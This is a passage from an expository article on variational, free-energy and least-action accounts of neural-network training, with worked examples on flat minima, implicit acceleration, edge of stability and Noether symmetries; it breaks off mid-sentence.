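# Variational and least-action accounts of how neural networks learn

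## Action, variational bound and free energy: what each one is

Variational accounts of learning describe the training of a neural network, or the behaviour of an agent that training has produced, as the minimisation of one quantity. The idea comes from physics. In mechanics, a single condition on whole paths can replace Newton's force law, and in thermodynamics, the state of a gas at fixed temperature can be found by minimising its free energy. Physicists, statisticians and computer scientists have applied both methods to learning machines, and three terms recur in their work. An action assigns a number to a path. A variational bound assigns a number to a probability distribution, and that number is an upper bound on another that is usually too hard to compute. Different authors use "free energy" for at least three quantities, which agree only under particular conditions.

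### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In the notation of *Bulk-boundary decomposition of neural networks* (2025), neuron $i$ computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j + b_i$ and outputs $\sigma(z_i)$. All the weights and biases together form one long vector $w$, called "the weights" for short, so a network is a single point in a space with millions or billions of dimensions.

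Training moves this point. The loss $L(w)$ measures how badly the network with weights $w$ fits its data, as an average over $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. For classifiers and language models, $\ell$ is usually the negative log of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The total loss $nL(w)$ is then the negative log probability of the whole dataset, which links training to Bayesian statistics.

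Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps down the slope, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the entire dataset, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of $b$ examples. According to the textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a standard training run of the image classifier ResNet-50 takes 450,000 updates on batches of 256 images, and the same number of exact updates would need 5,000 times as much computation. The estimate equals the true gradient on average, but it is noisy, with a variance that falls as $1/b$.

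If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jumps of exact gradient descent merge into a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

Gradient flow has no randomness. It moves downhill from a given starting point and stops where the gradient is zero. SGD, by contrast, takes finite steps and is noisy. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) models SGD as a flow with an added random term, whose strength depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Researchers often call this strength a temperature, and at temperature zero the equation becomes gradient flow.

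### The action of a path

Newton's description of a moving particle is local in time: the force now fixes the acceleration now. Lagrange, about a century later, showed that the same motion follows from a condition on the path as a whole. Suppose a particle of mass $m$ leaves one point at time $t_0$ and arrives at another at time $t_1$, in a landscape with potential energy $V(x)$. Many conceivable paths $x(t)$ join the two events. The action gives each of them a number,

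$$A[x] = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \mathcal{L}(x, \dot{x}, t)\, dt, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} m \dot{x}^2 - V(x)$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity and the Lagrangian $\mathcal{L}$ is kinetic minus potential energy. (The script letter keeps the Lagrangian apart from the loss $L$.) The particle takes a path whose action does not change, to first order, when the path changes slightly.

Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, review the short derivation that turns this condition into an equation of motion. Replace $x$ by $x + \delta x$, where $\delta x$ is small and vanishes at both ends. To first order the action changes by

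$$\delta A = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\,\delta x + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \dot{x}}\,\delta\dot{x} \right) dt = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} - \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \dot{x}} \right) \delta x\, dt$$

The second form comes from integrating the $\delta\dot{x}$ term by parts; the boundary term drops out because $\delta x$ is zero at the ends. Since $\delta x$ can have any shape in between, the integral vanishes for all of them only if the bracket is zero at every moment:

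$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \dot{x}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For the Lagrangian above, the left side is $m\ddot{x}$ and the right side is $-V'(x)$, so the equation is Newton's second law.

Physicists call this the principle of least action, using "least" loosely to mean "stationary". Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, prove for a particle moving in one dimension that the action is a minimum when the path is short enough. For longer paths in most potentials, it is a saddle point, lower than the action of some neighbouring paths and higher than that of others. It is never a true maximum, though Lagrange wrote that it could be. Their analogy is a rubber band stretched along a great circle on a slippery sphere. If the band goes less than halfway round, it follows the shortest route and snaps back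 after any disturbance. If it extends past the point opposite its start, it still lies on a great circle, but a sideways pull makes it slide off to a shorter route round the back. No route is the longest, because adding wiggles always makes a route longer.

The mechanical picture does not fit training exactly. The variational problem fixes both ends of the path, while a training run fixes only the starting weights. The equations of motion also differ in order, because the slope sets the acceleration in Newton's law but the velocity in gradient flow. A marble in a frictionless bowl rolls back and forth forever, but gradient flow behaves like a marble in thick honey. Tanaka and Kunin attribute the gap between the tools of physics and the dynamics of learning to this difference in order, and special Lagrangians for optimisers are meant to close that gap.

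### Entropy, evidence and the variational bound

A variational bound comes from statistics and involves no motion. It requires a measure of spread and a measure of distance between probability distributions.

Entropy measures spread. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, motivate it by counting. Drop $N$ balls at random into a row of equally likely buckets, and ask in how many ways a given set of proportions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ can come about. For large $N$, the logarithm of that number divided by $N$ approaches

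$$S[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Only one arrangement puts every ball in the first bucket, so that distribution has zero entropy. The even distribution has the most possible arrangements and therefore the highest entropy. For continuous quantities such as weights, an integral replaces the sum. The entropy can then be negative, and only differences in entropy are meaningful.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$:

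$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average under $q$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters.

A Bayesian statistician begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights before any data have come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the data $D$ for given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior,

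$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the surprise. The integral runs over every possible setting of the weights, so computing the evidence or the posterior exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks.

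Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. The statistician picks a manageable family of distributions, for instance Gaussians, and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. That sounds circular, since the posterior is the unknown, but Bayes' rule breaks the circle. Substituting it into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)\big] + \log p(D)$$

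The evidence has come out as a constant that does not depend on $q$. The remaining average is the variational free energy,

$$F_{\mathrm{var}}[q] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w)\big)$$

and rearranging the previous line yields the bound:

$$F_{\mathrm{var}}[q] = -\log p(D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D)\big) \;\geq\; -\log p(D)$$

The variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and lowering it brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Its first term is the average misfit to the data, and its second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Machine-learning papers often flip the sign and maximise the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives the two together as one exact identity.

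Suppose there are only two possible weight settings, each with prior probability one half, and that the data have probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The evidence is 0.5, the surprise is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If $q$ equals the prior, its KL divergence from the prior is zero and the average misfit is 0.916, so $F_{\mathrm{var}} = 0.916$. This exceeds the surprise by 0.223, which is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Setting $q$ to the posterior lowers the free energy to its minimum, 0.693.

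Gottwald and Braun caution that saying a distribution minimises variational free energy means little until someone specifies the reference function it is compared with, that is, the model and the prior. Variational free energy measures the error between the distribution and that reference, as squared error measures the error between two numbers, and other error measures have the same minimum.

### Three quantities called free energy

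In thermodynamics, Helmholtz free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work at constant temperature and volume. Its formula is $F = U - TS$, with energy $U$, temperature $T$ and entropy $S$. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, apply the same formula to training. Under a fixed learning rate SGD does not come to rest; the weights keep jittering, and over a long time they trace out a distribution $p(w)$. The thermodynamic free energy of that distribution is

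$$F_{\mathrm{th}}[p] = \mathbb{E}_p[L(w)] - T\,S[p]$$

The average loss stands in for energy, and $S$ is the entropy of the distribution over weights. The two terms pull in opposite directions. With no entropy term the minimum puts all probability on the weights of lowest loss, and with nothing but the entropy term it spreads probability evenly. The compromise is the Gibbs distribution, $p^*(w) = e^{-L(w)/T}/Z$, where $Z = \int e^{-L(w)/T} dw$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Inserting $p^*$ shows why:

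$$F_{\mathrm{th}}[p] = -T\log Z + T\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p^*)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the minimum is $-T\log Z$, and only $p^*$ reaches it. The algebra is the same as in the variational bound, with $p^*$ in place of the posterior.

Authors define the temperature of SGD differently. Many set it in advance as proportional to $\eta/b$. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measure it after training, as the ratio $dU/dS$ of the change in average loss to the change in entropy when the learning rate changes slightly.

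Bayesian free energy is the negative log evidence. In the notation of Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, it is the value at $\beta = 1$ of $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature and $Z(\beta)$ averages the exponential of $-\beta$ times the total loss over the prior. Written out for $\beta = 1$:

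$$F_{\mathrm{Bayes}} = -\log p(D) = -\log \int e^{-nL(w)}\, p(w)\, dw$$

The free energy is a single number once the model, prior and data are fixed, with no distribution left to choose. Restricting the integral to the neighbourhood of one solution gives a local version. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) expands this local free energy in the number of examples to compare solutions that fit the training data about equally well.

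| Quantity | Formula | What it is a number for |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic free energy | $\mathbb{E}_p[L] - T\,S[p]$ | any distribution over weights, at a given temperature |
| Variational free energy | $\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(D \mid w)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p(w))$ | any approximate posterior, for a given model and dataset |
| Bayesian free energy | $-\log p(D)$ | a model with its prior, or one region of its weight space |

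The first two become the same when the energy includes the prior. Put $E(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$ in place of the loss and set $T = 1$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[E(w)] - S[q] = F_{\mathrm{var}}[q]$$

for every $q$. *Advancing Optimal Subset Oracle via Learning Relaxation of Neural Set Functions* (2026) states the same condition for a different kind of model: its variational free energy equals the negative ELBO once the temperature factor is one.

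Temperature one here refers to the total loss, whereas neural-network training uses the average loss, which is smaller by a factor of $n$. If the prior is flat over the region of interest, with density $c$, then $F_{\mathrm{var}}[q] = n\left(\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \tfrac{1}{n}S[q]\right) - \log c$. In terms of the average loss, ordinary Bayesian inference therefore has temperature $1/n$, which falls as data accumulate. Statisticians can also change the temperature deliberately. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, uses a "tempered" posterior proportional to $e^{-\beta n L(w)}p(w)$, which is the ordinary posterior at $\beta = 1$ and corresponds to a temperature of $1/(\beta n)$ on the average loss. The definition of SGD does not ensure that its noise matches $\beta = 1$.

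The variational and Bayesian quantities differ by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D))$, so they are equal only when $q$ is the exact posterior. All three quantities therefore agree only when the energy includes the prior, the temperature on the total loss is one, and the distribution equals the posterior. Otherwise, a result about one of them needs further argument before it applies to the others.

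The term "free energy" is used in more than one sense. *Knowing one's place*, a paper on how cells find their positions in a growing body, uses "thermodynamic free energy" for the log evidence, which is the Bayesian free energy up to sign. Gottwald and Braun distinguish a free energy that trades off energy against uncertainty from one used as a tool for approximate inference. They hold that the two share a name because their formulas look alike, though their motivations differ.

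Action and free energy are also easy to confuse, since the calculus of variations underlies both. *Forced Friends*, a critique of the free energy principle in neuroscience, is subtitled "Why the Free Energy Principle Is Not the New Hamilton's Principle". Hamilton's principle is the stationary-action rule above. An action takes a path as its argument, while each of the free energies takes a distribution or a model, so proving that a process lowers a free energy does not show that its path makes an action stationary.

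### Two valleys

In a simple example, a network has a single weight, and its loss has two equally deep valleys, far enough apart to treat separately. Near the bottom, the wide valley has the shape $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\, w^2$ and the sharp one $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8\, w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom, so their curvatures are 2 and 8. The weight moves downhill while random noise of constant strength disturbs it, at temperature $T = 0.1$. Physicists call this Langevin dynamics, and its long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution.

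Inside a valley of curvature $k$ that distribution is a Gaussian with variance $T/k$, which is 0.05 for the wide valley and 0.0125 for the sharp one. The average loss above the bottom is half the curvature times the variance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\cdot\frac{T}{k} = \frac{T}{2} = 0.05$$

The average loss doesn't depend on the curvature, so it is the same in the wide valley and the narrow one. The weight strays further from the minimum in the wide valley, but the loss rises more slowly there, and the two effects cancel exactly.

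Entropy can. For a Gaussian it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,T/k)$, which comes to about $-0.079$ in the wide valley and $-0.772$ in the sharp one. The difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(8/2) \approx 0.693$. The free energies, measured from the common bottom, are

$$F_{\text{wide}} = 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.079 \approx 0.058, \qquad F_{\text{sharp}} = 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.772 \approx 0.127$$

To match the wide valley's free energy, the sharp valley would have to be deeper by $0.1 \times 0.693 \approx 0.069$. At equal depth, a weight that can cross between the valleys spends two thirds of its time in the wide one. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) lists flat minima as the counterpart of high-entropy basins, and this calculation explains the correspondence.

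The preference depends on temperature and dimension. If the sharp valley is deeper by 0.02, the wide valley still has the lower free energy at $T = 0.1$, but the sharp valley has the lower free energy below $T \approx 0.029$. In a network with a hundred independent directions, each with the same four-to-one ratio of curvatures, the entropy advantages add up, and the sharp valley would need to be deeper by 6.9 to match the wide valley's free energy at $T = 0.1$.

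The same numbers have a Bayesian reading if the loss is an average negative log probability over ten examples, so that $1/n = 0.1$, and the prior is flat. The local Bayesian free energies then differ by 0.693, and the wide valley has twice the posterior probability of the sharp one. With $n$ examples, a depth difference of $0.693/n$ offsets the difference in width, so depth matters more as $n$ grows.

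For SGD in a quadratic valley of curvature $k$, with gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per example, equal in all directions, *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* derives a long-run variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2bk)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. This matches the Gibbs variance with $T = \eta\sigma^2/(2b)$, so halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves the temperature. In 10,000 simulated runs on a valley with curvatures 0.2 and 4, the chapter reports variances of 0.2544 and 0.0157, compared with 0.2525 and 0.0156 from the exact formula. In a regression on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements, where the noise came from actual batches, the excess loss was 0.0042, compared with a predicted 0.0041.

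The match holds only when the step size $\eta$ is small. SGD is unstable in a valley of curvature $k$ once $\eta$ exceeds $2/k$, which is 0.25 for the sharp valley and 1 for the wide one. Between those rates the weight cannot stay in the sharp valley, however deep it is, and the free energy formula does not account for this. The match can also fail because of the noise. In real networks, as Huang and Deng stress, the noise varies with direction and with the weights, so the long-run distribution need not be a Gibbs distribution. If a model can fit every example exactly, the noise vanishes at the bottom of the valley.

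### What the accounts describe

Researchers use these quantities to describe either the path of the weights during training, including where it settles, or the behavior of a trained agent, which perceives and acts while its weights may not change at all. The same symbols mean different things in the two cases. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) writes variational free energy exactly as above, but its unknowns are the hidden states of a changing world and its data are incoming observations.

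Most of the positions concern training. One holds that the weights follow a path of stationary action, with the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as kinetic energy; Tanaka and Kunin defend a version of it. A second treats least action as a design rule, deriving networks and learning rules from a chosen action instead of looking for an action in existing ones. A third holds that noisy SGD performs variational inference, so training ends in something like an approximate posterior. A fourth holds that free energy determines which of many well-fitting solutions a network learns. In Cullen and colleagues' careful version, Bayesian free energy ranks the solutions, and the optimiser's dynamics determine when the weights move from one to another.

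The remaining positions concern agents. Active inference is the view that an agent perceives and acts to keep its variational free energy low, and plans using expected free energy, a related quantity that covers future outcomes. More recently, researchers have looked for a least-action pattern in the measured behaviour of agents built on language models.

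## The view that training follows a path of stationary action

A particle that obeys the principle of stationary action conserves its energy, so a network that trained this way would never settle. Gradient flow settles because it is first order in time and has no inertia. An action that describes training must therefore have stationary paths along which energy decreases and, in some limit, inertia vanishes.

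### Friction inside the Lagrangian

Physicists have a standard device for friction, and Tanaka and Kunin begin from it. They multiply the whole Lagrangian by a factor that grows exponentially with time:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\dot w,t) = e^{\mu t/m}\left(\tfrac12 m|\dot w|^2 - L(w)\right)$$

Here $m$ is a mass, $\mu$ is a friction coefficient, and the loss takes the place of potential energy. The left side of the Euler–Lagrange equation is the time derivative of $e^{\mu t/m}\,m\dot w$, which the product rule turns into $e^{\mu t/m}(m\ddot w + \mu\dot w)$. The right side is $-e^{\mu t/m}\nabla L$. The exponential cancels and leaves a particle with friction:

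$$m\ddot w + \mu\dot w = -\nabla L(w)$$

If the mass shrinks to zero while the friction stays fixed, the acceleration term disappears and gradient flow remains. *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) calls this the "massless limit". The limit works only for the equation of motion, because the exponent $\mu t/m$ in the Lagrangian goes to infinity as $m$ goes to zero. This route therefore does not produce a Lagrangian for gradient flow.

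The idea entered machine learning through a puzzle about speed. A loss is convex if it curves upward everywhere, so that it has no separate valleys. On such losses, plain gradient descent brings the excess loss down in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that achieves $1/k^2$ by taking each gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two positions. No method that uses only gradients can beat that rate in high dimensions. The proofs gave little idea why the method worked, and the lecture notes *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describe a search for a "generative mechanism" that would produce such algorithms. For very small steps, Nesterov's method follows

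$$\ddot w + \frac{3}{t}\dot w + \nabla L(w) = 0,$$

a particle whose friction fades with time. Its Lagrangian is $t^3\left(\tfrac12|\dot w|^2 - L(w)\right)$.

Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan (2016), in *A Variational Perspective on Accelerated Methods in Optimization*, placed this Lagrangian in a large family, the Bregman Lagrangians:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\dot w,t) = e^{\alpha_t+\gamma_t}\left(D_h\big(w+e^{-\alpha_t}\dot w,\; w\big) - e^{\beta_t}L(w)\right)$$

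The first term in the bracket is the kinetic energy. $D_h$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that depends on a chosen convex function $h$. $D_h(y,x)$ is the height of $h$ at $y$ above the tangent to $h$ at $x$. With $h(x)=\tfrac12|x|^2$, it is half the ordinary squared distance, and the kinetic energy takes its familiar form. The functions $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ set the damping and the relative weight of velocity and loss over time. Setting $\alpha_t=\log(2/t)$, $\beta_t=\log(t^2/4)$ and $\gamma_t=2\log t$ gives Nesterov's equation.

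If the loss is convex, $\dot\gamma_t=e^{\alpha_t}$ and $\dot\beta_t\le e^{\alpha_t}$, then the excess loss along any stationary path in this family falls at least as fast as $e^{-\beta_t}$. For Nesterov's choice this is $1/t^2$, which matches the known rate for his method. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization* (2016) adds a second Lagrangian for losses whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive value, and *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods* (2026) extends the construction to optimisation under constraints.

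According to *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2022), the family is closed under rescaling of time and contains flows that converge as $1/t^p$ for any power $p$. Following the same curve faster improves the continuous-time rate, but it cannot lift the $1/k^2$ limit on algorithms that use only gradients. The difficulty reappears in discretizing the flow.

Nesterov's path is often a saddle point of the action, although some accounts of this work described it as the minimiser. *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand, 2021) showed this by computing the second-order change of the action. On a quadratic loss with maximum curvature $k$, the path minimises the action only over short intervals and is a saddle over any interval longer than $\sqrt{40/k}$. If friction is constant and heavy enough that $\mu^2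 \ge 4mk$, the particle moves slowly to the bottom without overshooting, and its path minimises the action over any interval. With lighter constant friction, the path is a saddle over long intervals. Good acceleration requires light friction, so over long intervals the fast methods follow paths that make the action stationary but do not minimise it.

### A finite step acts like inertia

The theory so far covers accelerated methods on convex losses. Tanaka and Kunin bring ordinary gradient descent on neural networks into it, using the fact that real steps have a finite size. Let each step take a time $\eta$, equal to the learning rate, and suppose a smooth curve $w(t)$ passes through the successive weights. A Taylor expansion gives

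$$w(t+\eta) = w + \eta\dot w + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\ddot w + \dots$$

Gradient descent requires $w(t+\eta)-w(t) = -\eta\nabla L$. Dividing by $\eta$ and dropping the higher terms yields

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\ddot w + \dot w = -\nabla L(w)$$

This again describes a particle with friction, now with mass $\eta/2$ and friction coefficient 1. Tanaka and Kunin call the new term implicit acceleration. It seems to remove the obstacle, because gradient descent with finite steps is second order and loses its inertia only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

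The same expansion covers two common additions to gradient descent. Momentum carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the previous step, often 0.9, and weight decay pulls all weights towards zero with strength $\lambda$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{\eta(1+\rho)}{2}\ddot w + (1-\rho)\dot w + \nabla L(w) + \lambda w = 0,$$

and its Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = e^{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{\eta(1+\rho)}t}\left[\frac{\eta(1+\rho)}{4}|\dot w|^2 - L(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2\right]$$

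This is the strongest version of the claim that training follows a path of stationary action. The kinetic energy comes from the learning rule, the potential energy comes from the loss, and an engineer chooses every constant in the formula. The formula belongs to the Bregman family, but that family's convergence guarantee is not useful here. The bound $e^{-\beta_t}$ never shrinks because $\beta_t$ is constant, and the guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

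Zhang and colleagues' friction test shows when this path minimizes the action as well as making it stationary. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, the condition $\mu^2\ge 4mk$ becomes $\eta k\le\tfrac12$, which holds along every direction of modest curvature. With a momentum coefficient of $\rho=0.9$, it becomes $\eta k\le 0.0026$, so in a typical run with momentum the path is a saddle point of the action along many directions.

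The quadratic loss $L(w)=\tfrac12 w^2$, with a single weight, shows how accurate the correction is. With a step of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies $w$ by exactly $1-0.1=0.9$ at each step, while gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}=0.9048$. Substituting $w=e^{st}$ into the corrected equation gives $0.05s^2+s+1=0$, with roots $s=-1.056$ and $s=-18.94$. The slow root gives a factor of $e^{-0.1056}=0.8998$ per step, so the error in this factor falls from 0.0048 to 0.0002. After ten steps, the weight is 0.3487 of its starting value under gradient descent, 0.3679 under gradient flow and 0.3479 under the corrected equation.

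The fast root has no counterpart in gradient descent. It appears because a second-order equation needs a starting velocity as well as a starting position, while gradient descent needs only the position. Here the fast part shrinks by a factor of 0.15 per step, so it has little effect.

The picture changes as the step grows. Only the product of step and curvature matters:

| Step × curvature | Gradient descent, factor per step | Gradient flow | Corrected equation |
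|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.670 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | oscillation shrinking by 0.368 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | oscillation shrinking by 0.368 |

When the product exceeds 2, each step of gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, and the weight diverges. At 2.5, ten steps multiply the error by 58. The corrected equation remains stable at every step size, because a particle with positive mass and positive friction in a bowl always loses energy and comes to rest. No choice of constants in this Lagrangian will therefore reproduce the divergence.

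### Training at the edge of stability

This defect matters because many training runs don't stay well below the stability threshold. The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction, and on a quadratic, gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness of a neural network's loss tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then stays near that value. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that it appears across architectures, datasets and loss functions, and illustrates it with a three-layer network trained on the image set CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.5, where the threshold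 is 4.

The puzzle is why training survives. A quadratic approximation predicts growing oscillations, as *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out, yet the real loss does not blow up. The answer lies in how curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the weights oscillate with variance $\sigma^2$ along the sharpest direction around a slowly moving centre $\bar w$, and let $S$ be the sharpness. Averaging the gradient over the oscillation, to the next order in a Taylor expansion, gives

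$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\nabla L(\bar w) - \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and it grows with the oscillation. When the sharpness rises above the threshold, the oscillation grows, the push strengthens, and the sharpness falls again. If the two effects balance so that $S$ stays at $2/\eta$, the size of the oscillation must be $\sigma^2 = -2\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle/|\nabla S|^2$.

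This smoothed motion is the central flow, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes it as gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, with the oscillation acting as the constraint force. The original derivation was heuristic, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* identifies a regime, governed by a small parameter, in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the spikes in the loss and the swings in sharpness as well as the smoothed path. It criticises an alternative, rod flow, for missing how the oscillation stabilises itself at the onset.

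The consequences for the action view are mixed. The correction from implicit acceleration remains accurate in directions of low curvature. In the sharpest directions, where the product of step size and curvature is near 2, it predicts an oscillation that dies out within a few steps, but the actual oscillation persists. The central flow reaches the edge of stability without inertia, because it is first order in time. Its extra term depends on the gradient of the curvature, which is zero for a quadratic loss.

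Gradient descent with a finite step size still satisfies a stationarity condition, but the condition involves a pair of successive points rather than an integral over a path. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* defines a function of two points, called the edge coupling. Setting its gradient with respect to one of them to zero gives the exact gradient-descent update, without taking a limit of small steps. Subtracting the conditions for consecutive steps gives a recurrence that is stable up to $2/\eta$.

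### Noether's theorem and normalisation layers

In physics, a Lagrangian is most useful for connecting symmetries to conserved quantities. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of an action has a matching conserved quantity. For example, momentum is conserved if the laws are the same everywhere in space, and angular momentum is conserved if they are the same in every direction.

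The proof takes one line. Let $Q(w,s)$ be a transformation of the weights that depends on a number $s$ and does nothing at $s=0$. By the chain rule, the Lagrangian changes with $s$ at the rate $\langle\partial_w\mathcal{L},\partial_sQ\rangle+\langle\partial_{\dot w}\mathcal{L},\partial_s\dot Q\rangle$. The Euler–Lagrange equation replaces $\partial_w\mathcal{L}$ with the time derivative of $\partial_{\dot w}\mathcal{L}$, and the sum becomes a single derivative:

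$$\frac{d}{dt}\big\langle\partial_{\dot w}\mathcal{L},\,\partial_sQ\big\rangle = \partial_s\mathcal{L}$$

If the transformation leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, the right side is zero and the quantity in angle brackets, the Noether charge, stays constant.

Neural networks have many symmetries. Adding the same vector to all the weights that feed a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, leaves its output unchanged. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, computes the same function if the weights into a unit double and the weights out of it halve. Normalisation layers add a symmetry of scale. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the weights just before it doubles both the centred input and the divisor, and the output stays the same.

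Under gradient flow these symmetries lead to exact conservation laws. The loss is constant along a symmetry direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to that direction, and so is the motion. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives several known results this way. For weights before a normalisation layer, the motion is perpendicular to the weight vector, so its length never changes. The argument does not require a Lagrangian. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists as an open problem whether symmetry accounts for every conserved quantity, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) offers a geometric framework for relating symmetries to conserved quantities.

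Tanaka and Kunin study finite steps. A physical particle's kinetic energy usually shares the symmetry of its surroundings. For example, rotating a velocity doesn't change its length, so $\tfrac12m|\dot w|^2$ stays the same. But multiplying the weights by $1+s$ multiplies the velocity by the same factor and the kinetic energy by $(1+s)^2$. The kinetic energy therefore lacks the loss's scale symmetry, which Tanaka and Kunin call kinetic symmetry breaking. They demonstrate the effect by training two copies of the image classifier VGG-11 that differ only in the scale of their starting weights. Both copies start at the same loss, but their loss curves then separate.

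Noether's equation then describes how the charge moves. For scale symmetry the charge is proportional to $\langle\dot w,w\rangle$, which is half the rate of change of the squared length $r^2=|w|^2$. The same law follows from multiplying the equation of motion by $w$. With mass $m=\eta(1+\rho)/2$ and friction $\mu=1-\rho$, and using $\langle w,\nabla L\rangle=0$,

$$m\frac{d^2r^2}{dt^2}+\mu\frac{dr^2}{dt} = 2m|\dot w|^2-2\lambda r^2$$

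Motion lengthens the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. Without momentum or decay, each step is perpendicular to $w$, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length grows by $\eta^2|\nabla L|^2$. Substituting $m=\eta/2$ and $\mu=1$ into the equation and keeping the leading term gives the same growth per step. This agreement supports the formula, but it also shows that the simplest case can be derived without the Lagrangian.

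The length matters because it controls the speed of learning. Only the direction $\hat w=w/r$ affects the network's output, and the direction obeys

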